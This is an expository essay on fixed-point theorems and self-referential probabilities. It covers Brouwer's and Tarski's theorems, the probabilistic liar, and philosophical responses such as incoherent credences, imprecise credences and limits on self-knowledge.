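# Continuity conditions for consistent self-referential probabilities

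## How a belief about itself becomes a fixed-point problem

A probability is self-referential when the event it concerns depends on that same probability. A candidate's confidence before an interview can affect how it goes. A forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can break the bank. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for such cases in 1948 and illustrated it with a run on a fictitious bank, as Michael Biggs recounts in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). Formal logic has stricter examples, in which a sentence refers to the probability that a reasoner assigns to that same sentence.

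Any probability can be wrong because the reasoner lacks evidence, but a self-referential one can also be wrong because holding it changes the facts it was meant to match. The reasoner needs a number that is still correct after that change. Whether one exists depends largely on continuity, meaning whether a small change in the belief makes only a small change in the facts.

### A student and her confidence

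Suppose a student preparing for an exam gives probability p to passing. Her confidence affects how much she studies, so her actual chance of passing is a function f(p). This function is the response map, which takes a probability assignment to the assignment that would be correct if someone held or announced the first one. Her belief is self-consistent when f(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of f.

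Suppose that confidence makes the student lazy, so that if she believes she will pass with probability p, her actual chance is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. With no confidence, she works hard and passes with probability 0.9. If she is certain of passing, she barely studies and her chance falls to 0.3. Setting p equal to 0.9 − 0.6p gives 1.6p = 0.9, so the only consistent belief is 0.5625. She can also find this value by repeated correction. Starting from a confidence of 0.2, she calculates that her chance is 0.78 and adopts that as her new belief. But at a confidence of 0.78 her chance is only 0.432, so she corrects again, and the next values are 0.641, 0.516 and 0.591. Each correction overshoots, but the error shrinks to six-tenths of its previous size. After ten corrections she is within 0.003 of the consistent belief.

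This procedure fails when the reaction to the belief is stronger. If f(p) = 1 − p, the consistent belief is 0.5, but a student who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.8, then back to 0.2. She keeps alternating and never gets closer to 0.5, even though each correction is right.

Now suppose that she stops revising when her confidence p reaches 0.5. Her chance of passing is 0.8 if p is below 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise, so no belief is consistent with the chance it produces. An approximate fixed point is an input that the response map moves by at most a stated small amount ε. This map moves every input by at least 0.3, so it has no approximate fixed point for any ε below 0.3.

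*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) describes a starker case of the same kind, adapted from an example by Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is very bad at pretending. She gets the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below one half. Her response map therefore equals 1 for degrees of belief below one half and 0 for those of one half or more.

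One way to avoid the problem is to deny that Alice can know her own situation. Egan and Elga argued that a rational agent should never believe that her attitudes on a question run opposite to the truth, so Alice should not accept the description of her boss's policy even if it is accurate. Campbell-Moore replies that this does not help with a sentence of formal logic that has the same structure, because the link between that sentence and its probability is a theorem of arithmetic, which the agent cannot decline to learn. This reply seems right. In any case, whether a fixed point exists depends on f, not on what the student or Alice knows.

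### Brouwer's theorem

For a single probability, a consistent belief exists whenever the response map f is continuous. Let g(p) = f(p) − p. Since f(0) and f(1) are probabilities, g(0) = f(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0. If f is continuous then so is g, so by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive, and at that point f(p) = p. On a graph, the curve of f starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal.

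Repeatedly halving the interval locates the meeting point, which this argument leaves unknown. If f(0.5) is greater than 0.5, there is a fixed point above 0.5; if f(0.5) is smaller, there is one below. Ten such checks narrow the search to an interval shorter than 0.001. The method also works for steep continuous maps on which repeated correction fails.

Most problems involve more than one probability. Suppose a tutor tells a student her chances of a distinction, a pass and a fail. These are three non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the set of all such triples forms a triangle. More outcomes give higher-dimensional versions of the triangle, called simplexes. If the announcement covers a finite list of logically related sentences, the permitted announcements are the coherent ones, meaning those that obey the laws of probability and give logically equivalent sentences equal probability.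 They also form a flat-sided solid. None of these shapes has left and right edges, so the crossing argument no longer applies.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from the early twentieth century, covers them all. Border, in *Fixed point theory*, finds this form most useful: if K is a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a finite-dimensional space, and f is a continuous map from K to itself, then f has a fixed point.

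K is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside K. For probabilities, this means that any mixture of two permitted assignments is also permitted. In finitely many dimensions, K is compact if it is bounded, meaning it fits inside some ball of finite radius, and closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of points in K. A map is continuous at a point if its output can be kept as close as we like to its output at that point by keeping the input close enough to the point.

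The case of three grades shows how Border proves the theorem. Border cuts the triangle of announcements into many small triangles and labels each corner with a grade that has positive probability there and whose probability f does not raise. Such a grade always exists, because if f raised the probability of every grade with positive probability, the new probabilities would add up to more than 1. By Sperner's lemma, a counting result about labelled triangles, at least one small triangle carries all three labels. The same holds for finer and finer cuts. Because the original triangle is compact, some sequence of these fully labelled triangles closes in on a single point z. Because f is continuous, it raises none of the three probabilities at z. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after f is applied, so f cannot lower any of them either, and f(z) = z.

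A reasoner must set infinitely many probabilities to have one for every sentence of arithmetic. A fixed-point argument can still work, because Schauder's theorem extends Brouwer's to compact convex sets in infinite-dimensional spaces.

Each hypothesis matters, and a small example is enough to show it in each case.

Without compactness, a continuous map may have no fixed point. For example, a reasoner who refuses on principle to be certain of anything allows only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The map f(p) = p² is continuous and keeps her inside that range, but p² is less than p everywhere in it, so she has no consistent belief. If she starts at 0.5 and repeatedly corrects her belief, she gets 0.25, then 0.0625, and approaches 0, which she does not allow. If she did allow 0 and 1, both would be fixed points.

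Without convexity, a fixed point may not exist, as when a forecaster may announce only "yes" or "no". The economist Bryan Caplan proposed such a case as an argument for free will: if told whether he will raise his arm, he will do the opposite. The essay *Fixed points and free will* treats his response as a function that swaps two isolated points, so neither is fixed. The set of these points is compact, and the swap is continuous because isolated points have no near neighbours on which continuity could fail. But the set is not convex, because it contains nothing between the two points.

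Probabilities solve that problem. If the forecaster may announce any probability p that the person will raise his arm, and the person's actual chance of raising it depends continuously on p, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one announcement is correct. One reader of the essay objected that the correct announcement may be 50%, which doesn't help predict what the person will do. That is true, and it applies to fixed points generally, since a consistent probability need not be informative. The essay's author replied that a 50% forecast can still be wrong, because a person who chose the same action every time would soon refute it.

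Without continuity, cases like the student who stops revising at 0.5 become possible again. The essay describes a contrarian who behaves similarly. Given two actions, he avoids any action to which the forecaster assigns a probability of 75% or more, and otherwise takes action 0. If the forecast probability of action 0 is p, the actual probability is 1 when p is below 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so no forecast can be correct.

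It is less clear how often such jumps occur outside mathematics. *Fixed points and free will* expresses doubt that physical systems contain them, and points out that the resistance of a real transistor varies continuously with voltage, although textbooks idealize it as an on-off switch. A reader added that every computable function on the real numbers is continuous. A machine that receives p as an endless stream of digits can never determine, at the exact threshold, which side p is on. But jumps are a practical matter for some reasoners. A machine that stores p as a finite decimal can compare it with 0.75 exactly, and a sentence of logic can specify an exact threshold regardless of what any machine can measure.

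### Jumps that do no harm

Continuity is sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary. If confidence helps a student, her chance of passing might be 0.2 when p is below 0.5 and 0.8 when p is 0.5 or more. This map jumps at the same point and by the same amount as the map for the student who stops revising, but it jumps upwards and has two fixed points, 0.2 and 0.8.

More confidence never hurts this student, and that alone guarantees a consistent belief. A map is increasing if a larger input never gives a smaller output. Tarski proved in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (1955) that every increasing map of a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The result is called the Knaster–Tarski theorem because Tarski and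 Bronisław Knaster had proved a special case in 1927.

The proof does not use continuity. Let u be the least upper bound of the set of all x with f(x) ≥ x. Since f is nondecreasing, every x in the set satisfies x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). Thus f(u) is also an upper bound, which gives u ≤ f(u). Applying f to both sides gives f(u) ≤ f(f(u)), so f(u) is in the set and cannot exceed u. Hence f(u) = u. This u is the greatest fixed point, and the mirror-image argument gives the least one.

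For a single probability, Tarski combined the two conditions into one, which allows a map to rise and fall freely but to jump only upwards. More exactly, at each point d, the values that f approaches from the left are at most f(d), and those it approaches from the right are at least f(d). Continuous maps and increasing maps both qualify, and every such map of the interval to itself has a fixed point. A response map with no fixed point must therefore drop somewhere from on or above the diagonal to on or below it. Other drops cannot by themselves prevent a fixed point. For example, if f is 0.9 below 0.3 and 0.6 from 0.3 up, both values lie above the diagonal at the drop, and 0.6 is a fixed point.

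This gives a simple test for one probability, which is to check for drops across the diagonal, but the test does not carry over well to several. Tarski remarked that his theorem about upward jumps fails for complete lattices in general. The theorem for increasing maps does hold for several separate probabilities, such as a student's chances in two exams where confidence in either one helps with both. It does not fit the three grades, because their probabilities add up to 1 and raising one lowers another. Two different announcements are therefore never comparable, since neither can be at least as high as the other on every grade. For coherent probabilities over competing outcomes, the main tools are Brouwer's theorem and its relatives, including Kakutani's theorem, which allows set-valued maps.

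### Existence, uniqueness and reachability

The theorems of Brouwer and Tarski guarantee that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique or that the reasoner can reach it.

Banach's 1922 theorem guarantees all three, but it requires a much stronger condition. The map f must be a contraction, meaning that there is a number c < 1 such that |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ c|p − q| for all p and q. If the space is complete, meaning that any sequence whose terms eventually all get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit inside the space, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated correction converges to it from every starting point. The fixed point is unique because f would leave the distance between two distinct fixed points unchanged, while a contraction has to shrink it. Repeated correction converges because each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most c.

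The map 0.9 − 0.6p is a contraction with c = 0.6, and each further correct decimal digit takes about four and a half corrections. With c = 0.999, each digit takes about 2,300. The map 1 − p preserves distances exactly, so c would have to be 1, and Banach's theorem does not apply. The map still has a unique fixed point, so Banach's condition is not necessary for uniqueness.

When repeated correction leads to a cycle, another method may still reach the fixed point. A student with the map 1 − p can instead move just halfway towards each corrected figure. From 0.2 the corrected figure is 0.8, so she moves to 0.5, which is the fixed point. Averaging in this way leaves the fixed points unchanged, so it cannot create one where none exists. The student who stops studying at 0.5 has no fixed point, and she would go from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.35, 0.575 and 0.3875, without ever settling.

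Even when corrections converge, their limit may not be a fixed point. Let f(p) be halfway between p and 0.5 when p is below 0.5, and let f(p) = 0.2 from 0.5 up. Starting at 0.2, the corrections run 0.35, 0.425, 0.4625 and converge to 0.5. But f(0.5) is 0.2, and the map has no fixed point, although it has approximate fixed points just below 0.5 for every ε > 0. If we change only the upper part, so that f(p) = 0.9 from 0.5 up, the map is increasing and has a fixed point at 0.9. The corrections from 0.2 are still the same, so no finite run of them distinguishes the two maps. Where f is continuous, the limit of a convergent run of corrections is always a fixed point.

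For increasing maps, a theoretical remedy is to start from the lowest value, correct it infinitely many times, take the limit, and begin again from there. In the example, the second run starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 in one step. Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, characterized the fixed points of increasing maps using such transfinite sequences, which continue past infinitely many steps. No person or machine can carry out this procedure, because the first run would have to complete infinitely many steps before the second could begin.

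Uniqueness also fails for some sentences, such as "this sentence is probable". *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) calls these the truth-tellers of probabilistic logic, after the classical truth-teller, "this sentence is true". If "probable" means "at least one half likely", the sentence is false when the reasoner gives it a probability below one half and true otherwise. Its response map is therefore 0 below one half and 1 from there up, so both 0 and 1 are consistent. Campbell-Moore gives an everyday version, modified from an example by Carr, in which a yoga student can do a handstand if and only if she believes to degree one half or more that she will manage it. She will be right whether she is sure she will succeed or sure she will fail. Consistency gives her no reason to prefer either belief, although she presumably prefers one of the outcomes.

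Some maps have more than one fixed point. If a lottery organizer sets the chance of a prize equal to whatever probability a forecaster announces, then f(p) = p and every number from 0 to 1 is consistent. The map f(p) = 3p² − 2p³ has just three fixed points, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the middle one is repelling. A reasoner who starts at exactly 0.5 stays there, but one who starts at 0.49 corrects to 0.485 and continues toward 0, while one who starts at 0.51 corrects to 0.515 and continues toward 1. The result therefore depends on where the reasoner starts and how she corrects herself.

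Scott Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Discussion* describes Brouwer's type of fixed point as non-constructive and notes that there may be no principled way to choose among several. It distinguishes this type from the diagonal kind, which logicians obtain by applying a function to its own code. Sentences about their own probability involve both. For any condition that a formal language can express, a diagonal argument produces a sentence that applies that condition to itself, such as "this sentence is probable." The argument does not settle whether a consistent probability for that sentence exists, which depends on the response map.

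### Four kinds of reasoner

The student could compute f(p) whenever she liked, but for a reasoner with beliefs about logic and mathematics, the response map may be uncomputable. Results about consistent beliefs depend on what the reasoner can do, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of reasoner.

An idealized reasoner may hold any mathematically definable probability assignment, even one that no program could produce. It can give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, including those with no proof of manageable length. Without further conditions, Brouwer's theorem guarantees consistent beliefs only for such reasoners.

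A limit-computable reasoner's beliefs are the limit of a computable sequence of guesses, with no computable signal that the guesses have settled. For example, the reasoner can guess whether a given program ever stops by running it, answering "no" while it runs and changing the answer to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "no", there is no general way to tell whether it is final.

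A computable reasoner is a program that, given a question and a required accuracy, returns a probability after finitely many steps. Its opinions usually change as it calculates, so a sentence about them has to name a time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses the example of a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks what probability you give to the claim that you will assign less than 80% to this very claim at 10 am tomorrow. The reasoner in that work is a logical inductor, a system that *Logical Induction* (2016) describes at length. It produces a computable sequence of prices for sentences, and these prices serve as its probabilities. Each day's price is computable, but the limit of a sentence's prices is in general only limit-computable.

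An efficient reasoner is a computable one that answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question and the number of digits required. For a question of 100 symbols, a method that takes the square of the length needs 10,000 steps. A method that doubles its work with every symbol needs about 10³⁰ steps, which no machine will complete. When *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* requires a sequence of sentences to be "e.c.", or efficiently computable, the questions have to meet this standard. A logical inductor is computable, but this requirement on the questions does not make it efficient.

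The same response map can have a fixed point that one kind of reasoner can find and another cannot. If a program can evaluate a contraction to any accuracy and the factor c is known, a computable reasoner can find the fixed point by repeated correction and can say in advance how many corrections are enough. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, because, as a reader of *Fixed Point Discussion* pointed out, there is a computable continuous map of the unit square to itself with no computable fixed point.

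## Threshold sentences that no exact probability fits

Some response maps have no fixed point, even for a reasoner with no limit on what she can calculate. Alice's promotion is one example, but it depends on her boss's policy. Arithmetic alone produces the same map in a language that can describe its own sentences.

### How a sentence comes to concern its own probability

Kurt Gödel's coding gives every sentence of a formal language a number, called its code. The language of arithmetic can then express statements about sentences as statements about their codes. Suppose we add a symbol P for an agent's probabilities, or credences. "P(n) ≥ 1/2" then means that she gives probability 1/2 or more to the sentence with code n. For readability, we write P(φ) for P applied to the code of the sentence φ.

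The diagonal lemma supplies self-reference. For any condition C(x) that the language can express, there is a sentence D such that arithmetic proves D equivalent to C applied to the code of D. Campbell-Moore proves it with a function sub(m, n). If m is the code of a formula with a blank in it, sub(m, n) is the code of the sentence we get by writing n in the blank. This is a routine calculation on codes, so arithmetic can express it. Let a be the code of the formula C(sub(v, v)), where v marks the blank. Writing a in the blank gives the sentence C(sub(a, a)), which we call D. By the definition of sub, sub(a, a) is the code of D, so D is true exactly when its own code meets condition C.

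Let C(x) be the condition that P(x) is less than 1/2. The lemma then gives a sentence L that is provably equivalent in arithmetic to "P(L) is less than 1/2". L is a threshold sentence, meaning that its truth depends on whether some probability lies above or below an exact number. It is also a probabilistic liar, a threshold sentence that is true only if its own probability is below that number.

### Why every value forces a different one

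Suppose the agent is coherent, so she gives L the same probability as the equivalent statement about P(L). Suppose also that she knows her own credences exactly, meaning that she is certain of the sentence "P(φ) ≥ r" whenever it is true and certain of its negation whenever it is false.

If P(L) is at least 1/2, she is certain that it is. She must then give probability 0 to the claim that P(L) is less than 1/2, which is equivalent to L, so P(L) = 0.

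If P(L) is less than 1/2, she is certain that it is less than 1/2. That claim is equivalent to L, so P(L) = 1.

A credence of 0.3 therefore forces a credence of 1, which forces 0, which forces 1 again. Like Alice's, the response map is 1 for credences below 1/2 and 0 for all others. It has no fixed point because it jumps down across the diagonal at 1/2. It also moves every input by at least 1/2, so it has no approximate fixed point for any ε below 1/2.

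The size of this gap depends on the threshold. Caie's *Paradox and Belief* (2011) uses a sentence with a threshold of 0.9. An agent who gives it a credence just below 0.9 would have to raise that credence to 1, a move of little more than 0.1. With a threshold of exactly 1, there is still no exact fixed point, but there are approximate ones for every ε above 0, because a credence just below 1 has to move very little. A credence of 0.999, for example, has to move by only 0.001.

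Coherence alone does not produce the clash. An agent can give probability 0.3 both to L and to the equivalent claim about P(L) without breaking any law of probability. She is then only 30% confident that her credence in L is below one half, even though it is 0.3.

The self-knowledge does not have to be certain. Michael Caie used a weaker assumption in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), and Bowen sets out his argument in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds. An agent called Hiro stipulates that a sentence means that his credence in what it expresses is below 0.5. Caie assumes only that Hiro is more than 50% confident in the truth about whether his credence is below 0.5. If it were below 0.5, he would be more than 50% confident that it was. But that is what the sentence expresses, so his credence in it would be above 0.5,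 which is a contradiction. His credence must therefore be 0.5 or more. He is then also more than 50% confident that it is 0.5 or more, which is the sentence's negation, so his credences in the sentence and its negation add up to more than 1.

So modest confidence is enough to produce the clash, provided that Hiro leans the right way at every value, even those extremely close to the threshold. The argument also requires little from the probability laws. Caie points out in the earlier dissertation that a similar argument requires only that credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1. Dempster–Shafer theory also requires this, although unlike standard probability it allows the two credences to add up to less than 1.

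### The ordinary liar and Tarski's theorem

The ordinary liar is a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not true". It leads to a contradiction if we accept the rule that every sentence φ is true if and only if φ, because λ is then true if and only if it is not true. The diagonal lemma produces λ in any language that contains arithmetic and its own truth predicate. It follows that no consistent language of this kind can define a truth predicate that satisfies the rule for all its own sentences, which is Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

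The liar's response map swaps the truth values 0 and 1, as Caplan's contrarian swaps his two actions. If the map were continuous, allowing probabilities between 0 and 1 would guarantee a consistent one, but the response map of a threshold sentence jumps at the threshold.

Unlike the ordinary liar, a sentence like L can be true without contradiction, as Mahtani notes in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, a discussion of another of Caie's papers. L is true if the agent's credence in it is low. Problems arise only when we add assumptions about how she ought to think.

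Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), trace this difference to a paradox of Kaplan and Montague. The paradox shows that truth cannot obey both factivity, the rule that whatever is true is the case, and necessitation, the rule that whatever we can prove is true. If we replace "true" with "has probability 1", necessitation still looks right, but factivity doesn't, because a rational agent can be certain of something false. Dropping factivity allows a consistent theory of probability in which sentences concern their own probabilities.

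The derivation for L uses four assumptions that philosophers have questioned: that the language can express L, that the agent is coherent, that she has a single exact credence in L, and that she knows what it is.

### Restricting the language

A simple way to avoid the clash is to use a language that cannot express L. Tarski proposed a hierarchy of languages for truth, and probability can have one too. The lowest language does not mention probability, the next can describe the probabilities of sentences in the lowest, and so on. No sentence in the hierarchy can refer to its own probability. Another method, which Aumann and others have used, treats "the probability is at least r that" as an operator. It attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's code. Both methods still allow statements about probabilities of probabilities, which is enough for many applications.

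The objection to these restricted languages is that they exclude too much. Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) gives the example "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", which they cannot easily express because it generalizes over all of Billy's beliefs. Self-reference can also arise by accident. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says that he has no high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark was partly about itself, although its wording doesn't show this. A grammatical ban on self-reference would then have to forbid an ordinary remark.

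Caie argues that sentences like Hiro's are not meaningless merely because they refer to themselves. The example is a blackboard whose only sentence states that whatever the sentence on that blackboard expresses is untrue. Someone could have written "2 + 2 = 5" there instead, and the sentence on the blackboard would then have expressed something untrue. Putting "It is possible that" in front of the original sentence therefore produces a true sentence. Since a meaningless sentence could not be part of a true one, the original sentence must be meaningful.

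Restricting the language does not help Alice, because her boss's policy links the promotion to her confidence whatever language she uses. Campbell-Moore points out that adding this link to an operator language as an axiom brings the problem back.

### Letting credences be incoherent

Caie concluded in 2013 that we should give up coherence as a requirement of rationality. If we keep it, a rational agent faced with such a sentence must be ignorant of her own credences, and Caie finds it implausible that rationality could require this. Hiro has done nothing wrong, so some rational state should be open to him.

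Caie also used two of the standard arguments for coherence against it. One is based on accuracy, which is how close credences are to 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones. For ordinary sentences, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the facts turn out. But Hiro's credence affects the facts, so Caie compares credences only by how accurate they would be if Hiro held them.

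Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding the squared errors for the sentence and its negation. If Hiro's credence in the sentence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so his error on it is at least 0.5. He can be certain of the negation without error, so the lowest possible total is 0.25. If his credence is below 0.5, the sentence is true and the total is more than 0.25. The most accurate credences are therefore 0.5 for the sentence and 1 for its negation, which add up to 1.5 and so are incoherent. The best coherent state gives 0.5 to each and has a total inaccuracy of 0.5, twice the minimum.

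Betting gives a similar result. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a £1 bet on any sentence at a price equal to her credence in it. A bookmaker who knows her credence in L also knows whether L is true. If her price is 60p, L is false, so he sells her the bet and she loses 60p. If her price is 40p, L is true, so he buys the bet from her and she pays out £1, for a net loss of 60p. Whatever her credences, he can guarantee that she loses money, so she can only limit the loss. If he also bets on the negation of L, a coherent agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 loses £1 in all, while Caie's incoherent agent loses 50p.

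In a 2014 paper, Caie made the same kind of case against an argument from calibration by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. An agent is calibrated if her credences match frequencies, so that about a quarter of the claims she gives probability 1/4 are true. A single claim cannot be a quarter true, so van Fraassen's test allows us to add similar claims. For instance, a credence of 1/4 that one card is a diamond passes if we add the same claim about each of the other 51 cards. Adding claims doesn't help with a probabilistic liar. The similar claims are all true if the agent's credence in them is below one half and all false otherwise, so the frequency never matches her credence.

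Mahtani replies that we should judge a state of belief without asking whose it is. The claim "S does not have any beliefs" is consistent, although S could not believe it without making it false. Similarly, a credence in the probabilistic liar could match the frequencies if someone else held it. Caie responds that calibration seems to matter only as a goal to strive for. If so, the fact that somebody else could reach it does not help the agent.

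A more serious objection to letting an agent count the effects of her own beliefs as gains in accuracy comes from a case by Hilary Greaves, which Bowen discusses. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. If she believes her eyes, her best credence about each of the ten is 0.5, for a total squared error of 2.5. If she denies that the child is there, all ten will certainly come out, and her only error is the denial, with a squared error of 1. By Caie's way of counting, Emily therefore does better to deny what she can plainly see. Bowen also describes a proposal by Konek and Levinstein to separate the act of adopting a belief, which we can judge by its effects, from the resulting state, which we should judge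 by how well it fits the world.

Campbell-Moore rejects both of Caie's modified tests. She argues in her thesis that they can require an agent to have negative credences or to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, and that the accuracy test depends on how we measure inaccuracy. According to PhilPeople's summary of her 2015 reply to Caie, she adds that the accuracy test conflicts with the betting test and also leads to failures of introspection. These failures are especially damaging because Caie gave up coherence to keep introspection.

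Campbell-Moore proposes instead that the agent estimate the accuracy of any credence using the credences she already has. An agent who gives L probability 0.6, and treats its truth value as fixed, expects the squared error of a credence q to be 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q². This is smallest when q is 0.6, so she has no reason to change her credence. Campbell-Moore also suggests that the agent should not bet at prices equal to her credences in this case. That seems right, since quoting such a price would let the bookmaker work out which side of the bet will win.

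This defends coherence against Caie's arguments, but it does not give L a stable credence. An agent who knows that her credence is 0.6 also knows that L is false, and given that knowledge, the most accurate credence is 0. Caie's own answer has a similar defect, because Hiro is certain that his sentence is false and still gives it a credence of 0.5.

### Replacing the single number

If no exact probability is stable, the agent might do without one. Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper develops this idea by extending a theory of truth that Saul Kripke published in 1975. Kripke's theory assigns truth in stages and leaves some sentences, including the liar, permanently undecided. Campbell-Moore's version assigns probabilities in stages and gives some sentences only a range of values.

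The construction starts with no information about probabilities, so every range is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The next stage settles simple claims about probability, such as "the probability that 2 + 2 = 4 is at least 1/2", and later stages settle claims about those claims. L's range stays at 0 to 1 throughout, because that range leaves the comparison with 1/2 undecided, and L with it. The range is therefore a fixed point. More information at one stage never leads to less at the next, so the step from stage to stage is increasing. Reasoning close to Tarski's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the process ends, without any appeal to continuity.

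Campbell-Moore also restates introspection with a truth predicate. In the usual version, if P(φ) ≥ r, the agent is certain that P(φ) ≥ r. In hers, if the sentence "P(φ) ≥ r" is true, the agent is certain of it, and likewise for its negation. The truth predicate in this theory applies only to sentences the construction has settled. The construction has settled neither "P(L) ≥ 1/2" nor its negation, so the new rule does not require the agent to be certain of either, and the derivation stops.

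This response mainly drops the assumption that L has a single exact probability, but doing so also gives up part of coherence. If λ is the ordinary liar, "λ or not λ" does not receive probability 1, although it is an instance of a law of logic. Oddly, the finished theory also contains L but does not count L as true. The theory uses ordinary logic, in which "P(L) ≥ 1/2" must either hold or fail. Since the construction never establishes it, it fails, and L therefore holds.

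In her thesis, Bowen reaches a related position by considering what a sensible person would do. She argues that if every definite attitude to a claim violates some norm of rationality, the agent should suspend judgment on it. Suspending judgment differs from having a credence of 0.5. Someone who suspends judgment on whether each of three coins of unknown bias will land heads should presumably also suspend judgment on whether all three will. Credences of 0.5 in three independent claims would instead make her 87.5% confident that at least one is false. Bowen represents suspended judgment by imprecise credence, a set of probability assignments rather than a single one. Each member of the set is coherent, so this weakens coherence much less than Caie's proposal does.

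Dropping the single credence also undermines Caie's premise that if a person's credence is not 0.5 or more, she should normally be confident that it isn't. As Bowen notes, this is much less plausible if the reason is that she has no single credence.

The response map can send a set of probabilities to itself. For L, the map swaps 0 and 1, so it sends the set {0, 1} to itself. Campbell-Moore has since defended a view of this kind in *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021), which uses fixed points to find indeterminate states of belief that do not undermine themselves.

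The main difficulty is that sentences can also refer to sets of credences. Consider a sentence R that is true if and only if some probability in the agent's set for R is below 1/2. If the set has such a member, R is true and she should be certain of it. If it has none, R is false and she should be certain of that. The same jump therefore recurs one level up, which philosophers call a revenge problem. Bowen accepts that such problems arise, but replies that the agent's attitude to R should be indeterminate and represents that attitude by a set of sets of probabilities. A further sentence about indeterminate attitudes requires another step of the same kind, and so on without end. The method can handle each sentence in turn, but the agent never reaches a level where she can describe all her own attitudes without facing another such sentence.

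Campbell-Moore's thesis also examines a method that keeps ordinary probabilities but never settles on one assignment. In one version, the probability of a sentence is the proportion of earlier stages at which it was true. If L is true at the start, its proportion is 1, which makes it false at the next stage. The proportions then run 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2, but L is false when its probability is exactly 1/2. Campbell-Moore continues the sequence past infinitely many stages and acknowledges that picking out any one stage as correct is problematic.

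### Limiting self-knowledge

The remaining option is to keep the language, coherence and single-number credences, and accept that the agent does not know her own credences exactly. Timothy Williamson had already argued on other grounds that people are not always in a position to know their own states of mind. Caie objects that rationality would then require ignorance, when it should at least be possible for a rational agent to know what she thinks. This objection has force against large failures of self-knowledge but less against small ones, which would matter only to an agent who has to tell apart almost equal credences.

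Cieśliński and colleagues worked out which principles are consistent with each other if we keep the other assumptions. Their basic system, RKf, contains a theory of the rational numbers and the usual probability laws for finitely many sentences, such as the law that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It also has the rule of necessitation, so anything the system proves receives probability 1. RKf is consistent, and all its theorems are true on a standard interpretation of the numbers.

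The system allows very little introspection. It becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that whenever the agent is certain of φ, she is certain that she is certain of it. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "P(λ) is not 1". If she were certain of λ, the axiom would make her certain that P(λ) = 1, and so certain that λ is false, which is incoherent. The system therefore proves that P(λ) is not 1. This is equivalent to λ, so the system also proves λ, and by necessitation P(λ) = 1, a contradiction. The last step requires the axiom to be part of the system, so that its consequences receive probability 1. The proof does not rule out an agent who satisfies the axiom without being certain that she does.

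The corresponding axiom for uncertainty, that an agent who is not certain of φ is certain that she is not certain of it, also fails. Cieśliński and colleagues show, however, that RKf is consistent with the principle that if an agent is certain that she is certain of φ, then she is certain of φ. Their proof uses an interpretation whose only probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1.

Necessitation works for each proved sentence separately, but no consistent extension of RKf can prove the general statement that everything it proves has probability 1. The system proves that "0 = 1" has probability 0, so if it proved the general statement, it could also prove that "0 = 1" is not provable in it. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

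Adding countable additivity, a law for infinitely many sentences, causes a different problem. The law requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that some number up to n has it. The system remains consistent but becomes ω-inconsistent, meaning it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each particular number, that it does not. Cieśliński and colleagues regard this as almost as bad as a contradiction, and recommend RKf as the background for studying disputed principles. Campbell-Moore's Kripke-style theory has the advantage that it can satisfy a version of countable additivity.

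They also tested a reflection principle, which requires a probability assignment to be right about its own values. In this version, an agent's probability for φ, on the assumption that P(φ) = a, must be a. Van Fraassen thought the principle uncontroversial, but it is inconsistent with RKf. If P(λ) = 1, λ is false, so its probability on that assumption is 0, but the principle requires 1. The principle applies only to assumptions with positive probability, so the agent must give "P(λ) = 1" probability 0. That makes her certain of λ, and by necessitation she is also certain that P(λ) = 1, which contradicts giving it probability 0.

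Campbell-Moore proved that replacing exact values with intervals does not help if the intervals include their endpoints. Suppose the agent's probability for φ, given that P(φ) is in [a, b], must also be in [a, b]. Given that P(L) is in [1/2, 1], L is certainly false, so she must give this condition probability 0 and be certain of L. But then she is also certain that P(L) is in [0, 1/2], so the rule requires P(L) to be at most 1/2, which contradicts her certainty of L. Christiano and colleagues found that coherence and introspection are compatible if introspection applies only to open intervals, which exclude their endpoints.

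## Allowing slight uncertainty about one's own probabilities

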